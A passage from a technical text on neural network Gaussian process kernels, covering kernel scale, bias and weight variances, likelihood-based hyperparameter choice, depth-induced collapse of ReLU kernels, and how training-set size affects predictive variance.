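With noise, the scale of the kernel also affects the predictions. Since

$$\lambda K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I = \lambda\left(K + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\lambda} I\right),$$

multiplying the kernel by $\lambda$ at fixed noise has the same effect on the mean as dividing the noise by $\lambda$. What matters for the mean is the signal-to-noise ratio, the prior variance divided by the noise variance.

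The table shows the effect for ten hidden layers, no bias, a noise variance of 0.1 and one training example, with inputs scaled so that $k^0(x,x)=1$. The test and training inputs are at 90° to each other, and the ten layers raise their correlation from 0 to 0.872. The third column gives the fraction of the training target that the model predicts at the training input.

| Weight variance | Prior variance | Fraction of target predicted | Variance at the training input | Variance at 90° | Ratio of the two variances |
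|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.19 | 107 | 0.999 | 0.100 | 25.7 | 257 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.309 | 3.4 |
| 1.6 | 0.107 | 0.518 | 0.052 | 0.065 | 1.26 |

With the noise set to 1.6, the model treats about half of the observed value as noise, and the variance is almost the same at the training input as at an input orthogonal to it. Nearly constant variance across inputs, together with predictions well short of the training targets, suggests that the noise is too large for the kernel.

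The signal-to-noise ratio can also change which of two inputs has the lower posterior variance. Suppose a GP has prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1. Input A has a correlation of 0.9 with a training input measured once. Input B has a correlation of 0.8 with another training input measured ten times, and all other correlations are zero. The posterior variances are 0.26 at A and 0.37 at B. If the kernel shrinks by a factor of ten and the noise variance stays at 0.1, they become 0.060 at A and 0.042 at B. The order changes because the advantage of ten measurements over one grows as the noise increases relative to the kernel, and here it becomes large enough to outweigh B's lower correlation.

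### The bias variance and the fixed point

A positive bias variance adds a constant to the size at every layer, and if $\sigma_w^2$ is below 2, the sizes converge. Setting $q_l = q_{l-1} = q^*$ in the size recursion gives the fixed point

$$q^* = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{1-\sigma_w^2/2}, \qquad q_L - q^* = \left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\right)^{L}(q_0 - q^*).$$

For $\sigma_w^2 = 1.6$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1$, the prior variance has a fixed point at 0.5. For an input of squared length $d$, the variance starts at 1.7 and falls to 0.63 after ten layers. The input's length affects the variance less with every layer, so a deep kernel with these settings gives almost the same prior variance to a bright image and a dim one, even without rescaling.

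The price is a faster loss of angular information. Once the size has settled at $q^*$, the bias supplies a fraction $\sigma_b^2/q^* = 1-\sigma_w^2/2$ of it at each layer. All inputs share this part, and the correlation obeys

$$1 - c_{l+1} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,\big(1 - f(c_l)\big).$$

Each layer thus multiplies the gap between the correlation and 1 by an extra factor of $\sigma_w^2/2$, on top of the effect of the correlation map. For $\sigma_w^2 = 1.6$ and sizes that start at the fixed point, two inputs with correlation 0 reach a correlation of 0.976 after ten layers, compared with 0.872 without a bias. If one of them is the only training input and there is no noise, the variance at the other is 5% of the prior variance, compared with 24% without a bias. The bias variance drops out of this formula. Near the fixed point, it sets only the scale of the kernel, and the weight variance determines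 how fast the kernel flattens.

A weight variance of 2 is the boundary between shrinking and growing signals, and it keeps the signal size constant when there is no bias. With a bias, the size at this weight variance grows linearly, as $q_L = q_0 + L\sigma_b^2$, so each new bias contributes a smaller share than the last and the extra loss of angular information slows. Above 2, the size grows exponentially and the bias soon becomes negligible. Lee and colleagues call the two sides of the boundary the bounded and unbounded phases. They found that accuracy was highest near the boundary and fell faster for deeper kernels as the settings moved away from it. This finding applies only with a positive bias variance. With no bias and no noise, the weight variance cannot affect accuracy, and 2 is just a convenient choice that keeps the numbers in range.

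### What a search by accuracy leaves open

In a 2017 grid search, Lee and colleagues tried every combination of 30 weight variances from 0.1 to 5.0 and 30 bias variances from 0 to 2.0 for each depth and activation function. They kept the best of the 900 settings on a validation set. Some of the winning ReLU settings appear below, with prior variances calculated from the size recursion for inputs of squared length $d$.

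| Training set | L | Weight variance | Bias variance | Test accuracy | Prior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 images | 100 | 1.79 | 0.83 | 77.4% | 7.9 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 20 | 1.45 | 0.28 | 92.8% | 1.0 |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 98.8% | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 7 | 1.28 | 0 | 36.1% | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 | 3 | 5.00 | 0.83 | 51.2% | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 3 | 3.31 | 1.86 | 55.7% | 33 |

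All these models have the same targets, 0.9 and −0.1, with a mean square of 0.09, but their prior variances range from 0.056 to 99. A prior variance far above the mean square of the targets may still be right, because the right scale also depends on how abruptly the labels change between similar inputs. But the search could not determine whether the scale was right. The noise was only the small amount needed for the factorisation, so in most of the grid the kernel's scale had practically no effect on the predictions.

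When the bias variance is zero, all 30 weight variances in the grid give identical predictions in exact arithmetic without noise. The search therefore selected 1.28 in that row because of rounding, the tiny noise term or the order of the search. Selecting 5.0 instead would have given the same accuracy but made every predictive variance more than 50,000 times as large. Two other selected values, 0.10 and 5.00, lie at the ends of the range, which normally means that the search should continue beyond it.

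Lee and colleagues observed that the GP's uncertainty correlates strongly with prediction errors. This does not determine the scale of the variances either, because a correlation stays the same when they are all multiplied by a common factor. The observation supports using the variance to rank inputs by likely error, but not to estimate the size of that error.

### Held-out likelihood

Held-out likelihood does depend on the scale. For a held-out target $t$ with predicted mean $\mu$, let $s^2 = v + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the predicted variance of the measurement. The negative log-likelihood is

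$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

The first term penalizes variances that are too large, and the second penalizes those that are too small. Multiplying both the kernel and the noise variance by $\lambda$ leaves the means unchanged, and the average score is best when $\lambda$ equals the average of $(t-\mu)^2/s^2$ over the held-out points. This average is also a quick test of the variances. It should be close to 1, and a value of 100 means that the variances are about 100 times too small. The score penalizes variances that are too small more heavily. If the model is otherwise correct, variances 100 times too small worsen the score by 47 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) per point, compared with 1.8 for variances 100 times too large.

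*Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared the NNGP with other methods on eight small regression datasets. On the yacht data, the NNGP had a lower root-mean-square error than a GP with the standard squared-exponential kernel (0.41 against 0.60), but a worse negative log-likelihood (1.07 against 0.49). The NNGP's negative log-likelihood has a large standard error, 0.27, probably because a few confident mistakes can dominate an average over about 30 test points. The validation set used to select the settings was just as small.

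Held-out likelihood measures only the sum of $v$ and the noise variance, so it can miss errors in $v$. Suppose the noise variance is 0.1 and the correct $v$ is 0.005. A model that doubles $v$ loses about 0.0005 nats per point, which is too little to detect with a test set of ordinary size. When noise dominates, a good likelihood is therefore weak evidence that $v$, the quantity a variance gate uses, is accurate. The score also covers only the kind of inputs in the held-out set, so it cannot confirm the variance on unfamiliar ones.

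### Marginal likelihood or a validation set

The marginal likelihood needs no held-out data. By the chain rule, its logarithm is the sum of the log probabilities of each training label given all the labels before it, in any order. It is therefore higher when the model predicts well from a few examples as well as from many. A validation set measures only predictions from the full training set, which is closer to how the model will be used, but it leaves less data for training and gives a noisy estimate when it is small. If the kernel describes the data well, the two methods should roughly agree. A large disagreement suggests that no setting of the three variances fits the data well.

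Lee and colleagues noted that the settings could be selected by gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood, but did not try it. Adlam and colleagues used validation sets to choose them. For their regression datasets they searched over two activation functions, depths of 1, 4 and 16, weight variances of 1, 2 and 4, bias variances of 0, 0.09 and 1, and 20 noise levels. They also allowed the output layer to have a weight variance of 1 and no bias, regardless of the other layers' values. For classification with a softmax, they ran 250 trials, kept the setting with the best validation log-likelihood, and found that performance was sensitive to the choice. The scale of the prior matters more in classification because a softmax turns large latent values into near-certain class probabilities, so a large prior variance favors confident predictions before the model has seen any data.

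For regression, separating scale from shape reduces the computation needed for the search. With the depth, $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ fixed, the covariance of the training targets can be written as $\lambda(K + gI)$, where $g$ is the ratio of noise to kernel scale. For any $g$, the previous section's formula gives the best $\lambda$ once $K$ is replaced by $K + gI$. After one eigendecomposition of $K$, each new value of $g$ takes only about $n$ operations to try. The final model uses the kernel $\lambda K$ and the noise variance $\lambda g$. Only changes to the shape parameters require a new kernel matrix, and if the bias variance is zero, the weight variance affects only the scale and is not a shape parameter.

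### What the data can identify

A search always returns some values for the hyperparameters, whether or not the data determine them. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves (2026), in *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes*, studied this for networks with one hidden layer and separate variances for the input weights, hidden biases and output weights. The variance of the signal that reaches a hidden unit is

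$$\sigma_z^2(x) = \sigma_u^2\|x\|^2 + \sigma_a^2,$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ belongs to the input weights and $\sigma_a^2$ to the hidden biases. To separate the two, they argue, the data must contain inputs of sufficiently different lengths. In high dimensions, randomly drawn inputs have nearly equal lengths and nearly equal angles to one another, with relative differences that shrink like one over the square root of the dimension. Quite different settings can then produce almost the same kernel matrix. Scaling all inputs to the same length removes the differences in length completely, so only the angles remain to determine the share of the bias.

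They also prove that the full kernel determines all its parameters, but only for a mixture of a smooth kernel and a leaky-ReLU kernel. The proof excludes kernels with a single activation function. Different parameter values can give the same pure ReLU kernel, so no data can distinguish them. For example, multiplying $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ by 4 and dividing the output weight variance by 4 leaves the kernel unchanged, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. Using one $\sigma_w^2$ for all layers, as in the recursion, removes this ambiguity by convention, so the fitted value has no independent meaning as the variance of real weights.

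The experiments of Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves are weaker evidence than the theory. They report stable estimates, but in the simulations the optimiser started from the true values. On two unrelated real datasets, one on superconductors and one on the release years of songs, the estimates were nearly identical. Once the targets had the same scale, the output weight variances were 1.031 and 1.032, and the noise variance was 0.00044 for both. This suggests that the optimiser hardly moved from its starting values. Restarting it from very different values would test this. If the runs end at different settings with the same likelihood, the data do not identify the settings.

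The song data also show how a badly scaled variance can go unnoticed. With 10,000 songs, the mean squared error was about 129 square years, but the average predictive variance, including noise, was only about 0.45, almost 300 times too small. The uncertainty score was the squared error plus the predictive variance, so it improved as the variance shrank. A likelihood would have exposed the problem because it divides the squared error by the variance.

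### A prior on the scale

One can put a prior distribution on the scale instead of fixing it. *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2021) does this for the variance of the last layer's weights. Given that variance, the infinitely wide network is an ordinary NNGP, so averaging over the prior gives a mixture of NNGPs whose kernels differ only in scale. The method works for any architecture that has an NNGP limit and no bias in its output layer.

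If the prior is an inverse-gamma distribution with shape $a$ and scale $b$, the mixture has a closed form. The outputs follow a Student's t distribution with $\nu = 2a$ degrees of freedom, which resembles a Gaussian but gives more probability to extreme values, especially for small $\nu$. Let $K$ now be the scale matrix of this distribution at the training inputs, which is $b/a$ times the kernel for a last-layer variance of 1. Without noise, the prediction at a test input is again a t distribution, with $\nu+n$ degrees of freedom, the same mean as the GP, and a squared width of

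$$\frac{\nu + t^\top K^{-1}t}{\nu+n}\;v(x_*).$$

The labels affect the width of the t distribution through $t^\top K^{-1}t$, which is large when they vary more than expected under the kernel. In the earlier example with one hidden layer and training inputs at 0° and 90°, the GP variance at 45° is 0.134 whatever the labels. With $\nu = 4$, the squared width of the t distribution there is 0.123 for targets of 1 and 1, and 0.155 for targets of 1 and −1. Fitting the scale by marginal likelihood moved the variance further, to 0.10 and 0.20, because that method puts no prior on the scale.

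The prior has less influence as $n$ grows. With 1,000 training examples, the t distribution has more than 1,000 degrees of freedom and is nearly Gaussian, and the factor in front of $v$ is close to the fitted scale, $t^\top K^{-1}t/n$. On a large dataset, the method therefore sets the scale automatically. Like the fitted scale, the factor is the same at every input. The closed form requires any noise variance to be multiplied by the same random scale. For other priors, Lee, Yun and colleagues draw scales from the prior and weight each by the likelihood of the labels, which takes almost no extra computation after a single factorisation.

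The measured benefits are modest. Compared with the NNGP scores published by Adlam and colleagues, the mixture had a better likelihood on five of the eight regression datasets and a worse one on three. The largest gain was on the yacht data, where the negative log-likelihood fell from 1.07 to 0.17. Some of the difference may come from tuning, because the NNGP was not rerun. For image classification with a softmax and approximate inference, Lee, Yun and colleagues left three classes out of training and then tested on all classes. The mixture lowered the negative log-likelihood from 2.17 to 2.07 on MNIST and from 3.42 to 3.34 on CIFAR-10, with almost the same accuracy. A uniform guess over ten classes would score 2.30, so on CIFAR-10 the model was still far too confident about the unseen classes, even with heavier tails.

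Lee, Yun and colleagues prove that if one draws a scale from the prior, initialises a very wide network with it and trains the network by gradient descent on squared error, the trained outputs are again a mixture of Gaussians, with mixture weights that still come from the prior over scales. Unlike in Bayesian inference, the labels do not change these weights, so the tails stay heavy however much data there is, and surprising labels do not widen the spread.

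## Choosing the depth of the kernel

Each ReLU layer moves every correlation closer to 1. With enough layers, the function values at all inputs are almost perfectly correlated, so the predictive variance at a new input hardly depends on its location. The largest usable depth depends on the angles between the inputs, the bias variance and the noise.

### How fast inputs become alike

Start with a bias variance of zero, and let $\theta_l$ be the angle whose cosine is the correlation after $l$ layers. In terms of this angle, the correlation map is

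$$\cos\theta_{l+1} = \cos\theta_l + \frac{\sin\theta_l - \theta_l\cos\theta_l}{\pi}.$$

For a small angle, $\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta$ is close to $\theta^3/3$ and $\cos\theta$ is close to $1-\theta^2/2$, so

$$\theta_{l+1} \approx \theta_l - \frac{\theta_l^2}{3\pi}, \qquad \frac{1}{\theta_{l+1}} \approx \frac{1}{\theta_l} + \frac{1}{3\pi}.$$

Each layer adds the same amount to the reciprocal of the angle. After $L$ layers,

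$$\frac{1}{\theta_L} \approx \frac{1}{\theta_0} + \frac{L}{3\pi}.$$

When $L$ is large, the second term dominates and the starting angle drops out. Every pair of inputs ends up about $3\pi/L$ radians apart, or 540/L degrees, and the gap between the correlation and 1 is

$$1 - c_L \approx \frac{\theta_L^2}{2} \approx \frac{9\pi^2}{2L^2} \approx \frac{44}{L^2}.$$

The same happens to opposite inputs, because one layer takes their correlation from −1 to 0 and the rest of the argument then applies. The limiting formula becomes accurate slowly as depth increases. For orthogonal inputs and 100 layers, it gives a gap of 0.0044, while the exact recursion gives 0.0036.

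By the formula for $1/\theta_L$, an angle halves after about $3\pi/\theta_0$ layers, so larger angles shrink faster: 10° takes 54 layers and 30° takes 18. The small-angle formula is rough at 90°, where the exact map needs only four to five layers. A deep kernel therefore first loses the difference between far and very far inputs, which matters most for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, proved the same rate with the same constant for a weight variance of 2 and no bias. Their result belongs to mean-field theory, which tracks the size of a signal and the correlation between two inputs through a random, infinitely wide network. *Dropout Universality* (2026), also in this tradition, uses the fixed point of the correlation to determine whether distinct inputs become indistinguishable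 with depth.

In mean-field theory, nearby inputs move apart with depth if the slope of the correlation map at $c=1$ is above 1, and merge if it is below 1. The boundary between the two cases is called the edge of chaos. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) credits this interpretation of the slope to Poole and colleagues. According to Hayou and colleagues, Schoenholz and colleagues used the slope to define a depth scale, the number of layers over which the gap between inputs shrinks by a factor of $e$.

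Poole, Schoenholz and their colleagues studied bounded activations such as tanh, for which large weight variances keep the limiting correlation below 1. For ReLU, Lee and colleagues note that every correlation tends to 1 at every weight and bias variance, so the best settings only slow the collapse. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth* (2019) describes convergence as exponential below the edge of chaos and slower than exponential on it. On the edge, Hayou and colleagues found that the gap between the correlation $c$ and 1 shrinks with depth $L$ like $1/L$ for smooth activations and like $1/L^2$ for ReLU. The rates differ because the kink in the ReLU puts a term of order $(1-c)^{3/2}$ into the correlation map where a smooth activation has $(1-c)^2$.

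### What the collapse does to the variance

Suppose the collapse has gone so far that all pairs of distinct inputs, training or test, have the same correlation $\rho$, and that all inputs have prior variance $q$. The function value at each input is then the sum of a random constant shared by all inputs, with variance $q\rho$, and an independent random term specific to that input, with variance $q(1-\rho)$. Training data can reduce uncertainty about the shared constant, but they give no information about the independent term at a new input.

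Without noise, $n$ training values leave the shared constant with a variance of $q\rho(1-\rho)/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. Adding the variance of the independent part gives

$$v = q(1-\rho)\,\frac{1+n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

This formula does not depend on the position of the test input. The variance is zero at the training inputs and has one fixed value everywhere else, so it only shows whether a test input exactly repeats a training input. Extra data barely change that value, because the fraction only falls from $1+\rho$ with one example towards 1 with very many. The mean is also the same at every new input, where it equals the average training target multiplied by $n\rho/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, a factor close to 1.

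The formula requires equal correlations, but they need not be close to 1, which matters for the neural tangent kernel (NTK). St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain that the normalised NTK matrix of a deep ReLU network approaches an invertible matrix, yet the predictor no longer distinguishes between inputs outside the training set. They cite Xiao and colleagues (2020) for the related result that the limiting predictor does not depend on the data. A well-conditioned kernel matrix therefore doesn't show that the kernel still distinguishes between inputs.

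The collapse is only partial at realistic depths. With one training input, no bias or noise, and the kernel scaled to a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance at a test input is $1-c_L^2$. The table gives this variance, calculated with the exact recursion, for test inputs at three angles from the training input.

| Hidden layers L | Variance at 10° | Variance at 30° | Variance at 90° | Ratio of 30° to 10° |
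|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.224 | 0.899 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.103 | 0.240 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0060 | 0.0071 | 1.65 |

With one layer, the variance at an orthogonal input is 31 times the variance at an input 10° away. With 100 layers, it is less than twice as large, and with 1,000 layers the ratio would be about 1.07.

The order of the three inputs by predictive variance is the same at any depth, because the correlation map never reverses the order of two correlations. This is not guaranteed with many training inputs, because the variance then also depends on how the information from different training inputs combines. Noise can also easily hide small differences in variance. With a noise variance of only 0.01, the predictive variance at 30° is 6.0 times that at 10° with one layer, and 1.17 times with 100 layers.

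### Collapse with a positive bias variance

When the bias variance is positive, the weight variance is below 2, and sizes are at their fixed point, the gap $1-c$ shrinks by the extra factor of $\sigma_w^2/2$ per layer from the previous section. For a weight variance of 1.6, this gives a depth scale of about 4.5 layers, so the gap soon becomes tiny. But the extra factor is the same for every pair of inputs, and the correlation map itself hardly changes the angles once they are all small. The ratios between the gaps therefore settle at values other than 1, even as the gaps keep shrinking.

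For input-layer correlations equal to the cosines of 10° and 30°, the ratio of the two predictive variances is 5.9 after ten layers and 5.1 after 100. Without a bias, the ratio after 100 layers would be 1.65. However, the two variances after 100 layers are only about $4\times10^{-12}$ and $2\times10^{-11}$ times the prior variance. Noise with a variance of $10^{-10}$ times the prior variance would reduce their ratio to about 1.2. Such a kernel can rank inputs when the calculation is almost noise-free, but not when the data have any realistic measurement error.

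The equal-correlation formula therefore describes the noise-free limit without a bias. With a bias and a weight variance below 2, the correlations all approach 1, but the noise-free variances do not become equal. In practice, noise removes this difference between the two cases. The useful comparison in both is between $q(1-\rho)$, the part of the prior variance that still varies between inputs, and the noise variance. When the noise variance is much larger than $q(1-\rho)$, a training input has almost the same predictive variance as a new one.

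### Accuracy and likelihood at different depths

In the grid search by Lee and colleagues, these depths won for ReLU kernels at each size of training set:

| Training images | Best L on MNIST | Best L on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 3 |
| 200 | 100 | 3 |
| 500 | 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 3 |
| 50,000 (MNIST) or 45,000 (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 3 |

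On MNIST, the best depth falls steadily as the training set grows. CIFAR-10 shows no such trend, and the best kernel has three layers in six of nine cases. The deepest of the best kernels has 100 layers, which may simply be the limit of the range searched. It is also unclear whether such depth helps much. With 100 training images, the 100-layer kernel classified 77.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 77.9% for the best trained network, which had two hidden layers.

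A kernel with 100 layers can win despite the collapse. All three MNIST winners at that depth had a weight variance of 1.79 and a bias variance of 0.83. For inputs of squared length $d$, these settings shrink every gap by a factor of about 200,000 over 100 layers, but they preserve the relative sizes of the gaps. With almost no noise, the calculation could still use the gaps, and the accuracy does not depend on their absolute size.

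With these settings and no noise, the predictive standard deviation at a test image is at most about 0.007, even if the image is orthogonal to its nearest training image. The targets are 0.9 and −0.1, so a misclassified image must have an error of at least 0.5 in one of its outputs. The 100-image model misclassified 23% of the test images, and for each of these, at least one output missed its target by more than 60 standard deviations.

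Lee and colleagues reported accuracy and mean squared error for their kernels, but not the likelihood, which would have shown the problem. Adlam and colleagues reported likelihoods, but they searched over depth together with the activation function and the variances, so their scores do not show the effect of depth alone.

A theoretical result helps to explain when extra depth should raise the likelihood. Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, studied the marginal likelihood of networks whose activation functions become more nearly linear as depth grows. For training inputs of equal length that are nearly orthogonal to one another, the contribution of the infinite-width ReLU kernel has the sign of

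$$\Big(\sum_i t_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i t_i^2.$$

So to first order, ReLU layers raise the marginal likelihood in this limit if the targets share a large enough common offset, and lower it if the targets average to zero. As with the collapse, the reason is that a ReLU layer makes orthogonal inputs positively correlated. This amounts to adding a constant that all inputs share, which helps only if the targets also share one. The targets of Lee and colleagues average to zero when the classes are balanced. But this result does not determine the right depth for MNIST, because real images are far from orthogonal and depth also changes how the kernel treats similar inputs. At finite width, Hanin and Jiang find a second contribution that is never negative.

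### Residual connections and shaped activations

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that each layer makes a correction to the signal instead of replacing it. A shaped activation is closer to a straight line than the ordinary ReLU. Both slow the collapse for the same reason. Without a bias, each layer of either kind changes the correlation by

$$c_{l+1} = c_l + \beta\,\big[f(c_l) - c_l\big],$$

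where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Such a layer makes only a fraction $\beta$ of the change made by a plain ReLU layer. When the angles are small, $L$ of these layers have about the same effect as $\beta L$ plain ones, so $\beta L$ serves as an effective depth.

For a residual layer, the new kernel is the old one plus $\sigma_w^2$ times the expected product of two ReLUs. Dividing by the new prior variance gives

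$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

At a weight variance of 2, $\beta$ is one half, so 100 residual layers bring the correlations between inputs about as close to 1 as 50 plain layers do. Hayou and colleagues proved more generally that unscaled residual connections keep the $1/L^2$ rate and change only the constant. The prior variance also doubles at each layer, so after 100 layers it is about $10^{30}$ times its starting value.

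Dividing the output of each residual branch by $\sqrt L$ solves both problems. It replaces $\sigma_w^2$ by $\sigma_w^2/L$, so the effective depth tends to $\sigma_w^2/2$ as $L$ grows. With a weight variance of 2, an infinitely deep network has an effective depth of 1. Its prior variance grows only by a factor of $e$, and the variance ratio between 30° and 10° stays near 7.8. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) uses this scaling to get a well-defined infinite-depth limit. In its experiments, learning rates carried over between residual networks of different depths only with this scaling. Its theory covers linear networks, so the paper provides evidence about training, not about the ReLU kernel's variance.

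The simplest shaped activation is a leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive values and slope $\alpha$ for negative ones. For this function,

$$\beta = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

A common choice is $\alpha = 0.01$, which gives $\beta = 0.98$ and so helps very little. To give 100 layers an effective depth of 1, $\alpha$ has to be about 0.87. As the network gets deeper, the difference between the two slopes must shrink like $1/\sqrt L$ to keep the effective depth constant.

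Hanin and Jiang arrive at the same scale. If the slopes approach each other faster, the network behaves like a linear one, and if more slowly, the kernel degenerates. At this scale, the infinite-width posterior is an ordinary GP whose kernel does not depend on the training data. Without noise, its predictive variance is the squared distance from the test input's features to the span of the training inputs' features, so it again depends on where the test input lies.

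Experiments with trained networks agree with the values of $\beta$. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, trained 100 networks of each kind on MNIST, with 96 layers of 64 units and no residual or normalisation layers. After two passes through the data, ReLU networks with the standard weight variance of 2 reached a mean accuracy of 49%, and leaky ReLU networks with a slope of 0.01 reached 51%. Networks with the slope adjusted to the depth averaged 93%, excluding 21 that diverged. At a third of the learning rate, the average over all 100 was 91%. Caesar also changed the scale of the first layer, so the slope may not account for the whole gain. These narrow networks are also far from the infinite-width limit, and their accuracy does not measure whether any predictive variance is correct.

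Caesar chooses the slope by measuring how much depth compresses the range of similarities. The starting gaps $1-c$ run from 0.001 to 1, a ratio of 1,000, and Caesar adjusts the slope so that this ratio shrinks by a factor of $e$ over the whole network. According to the correlation map, plain ReLU layers reach that factor between the third and fourth layer. A smooth activation can also control the compression, because its edge of chaos is a curve of possible settings, while ReLU's is a single point. With Caesar's rule for tanh, orthogonal inputs keep a gap of roughly one third at any depth, compared with 0.0036 for a ReLU kernel with 100 layers.

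These remedies matter most when the GP has to describe a particular deep network. Someone who only needs a good kernel can get nearly the same effect more simply by choosing a smaller $L$, because a fully connected kernel with 100 layers and an effective depth of 1 is close to the kernel of a single ReLU layer.

Zhang, Wang and Fan (2021), in *Neural Network Gaussian Processes by Increasing Depth*, propose a different architecture, which sums the outputs of many widely separated layers. They show that a network of finite width then converges to a GP as its depth grows. They also state that the smallest eigenvalue of its kernel matrix grows in proportion to the input dimension, which would rule out a collapse. But their theorem requires every layer to shrink distances. If every layer shrinks them by at least some fixed factor, the differences between the layers' outputs at two inputs add up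 to a finite total, while the network's output is divided by the square root of a growing number of units. In the limit, the network's outputs at any two inputs are then equal, so the kernel collapses completely. This conflicts with the stated eigenvalue bound, so anyone considering the method should first compute the kernel for a few inputs.

For the neural tangent kernel, St-Arnaud and colleagues prevent the collapse without changing the architecture, by stopping training early and letting the depth grow much more slowly than the dataset. A GP posterior has no stopping time, so only the restriction on depth applies to it.

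### Signs that a kernel is too deep

The recursion for the depth-$L$ kernel also produces the kernels for all smaller depths, so comparing several depths adds little computation to building the matrices. Each depth needs its own factorisation, but a sample of a few thousand training inputs is enough for a first check.

The first thing to check is the off-diagonal correlations, and the gaps $1-c$ show their differences more clearly than the correlations themselves. After 100 layers without a bias, inputs that started 10°, 30° and 90° apart have correlations of 0.9982, 0.9970 and 0.9964, which all round to 1.00 at two decimal places. The ratio of the 95th percentile of the gaps to the 5th can be compared with the same ratio at $L=1$. A large drop means that depth has removed differences that were present in the data. Without a bias, there is also a test that needs no comparison with $L=1$.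 If most gaps are close to $44/L^2$, the original angles hardly matter any more.

With a positive bias variance, the ratio of the gaps can look acceptable even when the gaps are too small to be useful. One can check this by multiplying the median gap by the prior variance and comparing the product with the noise variance, including anything the factorisation loop added to the diagonal. If the noise variance is 100 times the product, the kernel can distinguish inputs only where there are many similar training examples to average out the noise.

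The next check compares the predictive variance for ordinary test inputs with that for a few hundred plainly foreign inputs, such as random noise scaled to the same length. If the kernel is too deep, the variances in both groups cluster around a single value. Without observation noise, the equal-correlation formula gives this value from the average off-diagonal correlation. If the median variance of each group is within a few per cent of it, a variance gate cannot separate the groups.

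Bunched variances can have causes other than depth. Too much noise also flattens the variance, but it makes the predictions at the training inputs fall well short of their targets. In high dimensions, the inputs may be nearly equidistant before the first layer, in which case the variances already bunch at $L=1$, so a shallower kernel will not help. Depth is the likely cause only if the variances spread out again when $L$ is reduced with everything else fixed.

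A last check is to compare the deep kernel's log marginal likelihood with that of a fully collapsed kernel, which models the targets as one shared constant plus independent noise and has only two variances to fit. If the deep kernel's log marginal likelihood is no higher, the kernel captures nothing in the inputs that helps predict the targets, and its predictive variance does not indicate which inputs resemble the training data.

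## Choosing the size of the training set

With fixed hyperparameters, adding training data never increases the predictive variance, but the size of the reduction varies widely across inputs. The size of the training set therefore affects how well a variance gate separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and a threshold that works for one training set may fail for a larger one.

### Why another example never raises the variance

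After conditioning on $n$ examples, a GP is still a GP. Write $v_n(x)$ for its variance at $x$ and $k_n(x,x')$ for its covariance between two inputs. Adding an example at $x_{n+1}$ is then regression with a single example, with $k_n$ as the prior kernel:

$$v_{n+1}(x) = v_n(x) - \frac{k_n(x,x_{n+1})^2}{v_n(x_{n+1})+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

The last term is a square divided by a positive number, so the variance cannot rise at any $x$. It stays the same wherever $k_n(x,x_{n+1})$ is zero. For instance, opposite inputs have a correlation of 0 in a kernel with one hidden layer and no bias, so a first observation at $-x$ leaves the variance at $x$ unchanged.

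A GP trained on part of the data never has a lower variance than one trained on all of it, so a small subset gives an upper bound on the variance. Maeshima and Otsuka (2024) prove the noise-free case in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples* by inverting the kernel matrix in blocks. Their lemma states that adding data strictly decreases the variance. The example of opposite inputs contradicts this, but their use of the lemma requires only that the variance not increase.

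The Cholesky procedure computes the variance at $x_*$ as $k(x_*,x_*) - s^\top s$. The square of the $i$-th entry of $s$ is the amount by which the $i$-th training example reduces the variance, given the examples before it. Subtracting a running sum of these squares from $k(x_*,x_*)$ therefore gives the variance for every training set size up to $n$, with almost no extra computation.

Refitting the hyperparameters removes the guarantee that adding training points never raises the variance. For example, when the scale of the kernel with one hidden layer is fitted by marginal likelihood, a single target of 0.1 at 0° gives a variance of 0.004 at 45°. Adding a target of 1 at 90° raises that variance to 0.071, because the fitted scale becomes much larger. If the variance at some input rises when points are added, either a hyperparameter has changed or the factorisation loop has added a different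 amount to the diagonal.

### The variance at a point and the ratio between two points

As training data accumulate, the predictive variance at a test input can shrink while the ratio between the variances at two test inputs grows. Suppose all training inputs lie on a quarter circle, from 0° to 90° in a plane. One test input lies in the same plane at 45°, and the other is that input tilted 30° out of the plane. The kernel has one hidden layer, a weight variance of 2 and no bias, and the inputs are scaled so that every prior variance is 1.

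The tilt multiplies the cosine between the test input and each training input by $\cos 30° \approx 0.866$. With training inputs at 0° and 90°, the cosine falls from 0.707 to 0.612, and the correlation after the hidden layer falls from 0.755 to 0.686. The predictive variance, $v = 1 - 2a^2/(1+r)$, is then 0.134 in the plane and 0.285 out of it. The table also shows results with training inputs added at 30° and 60°, with and without noise.

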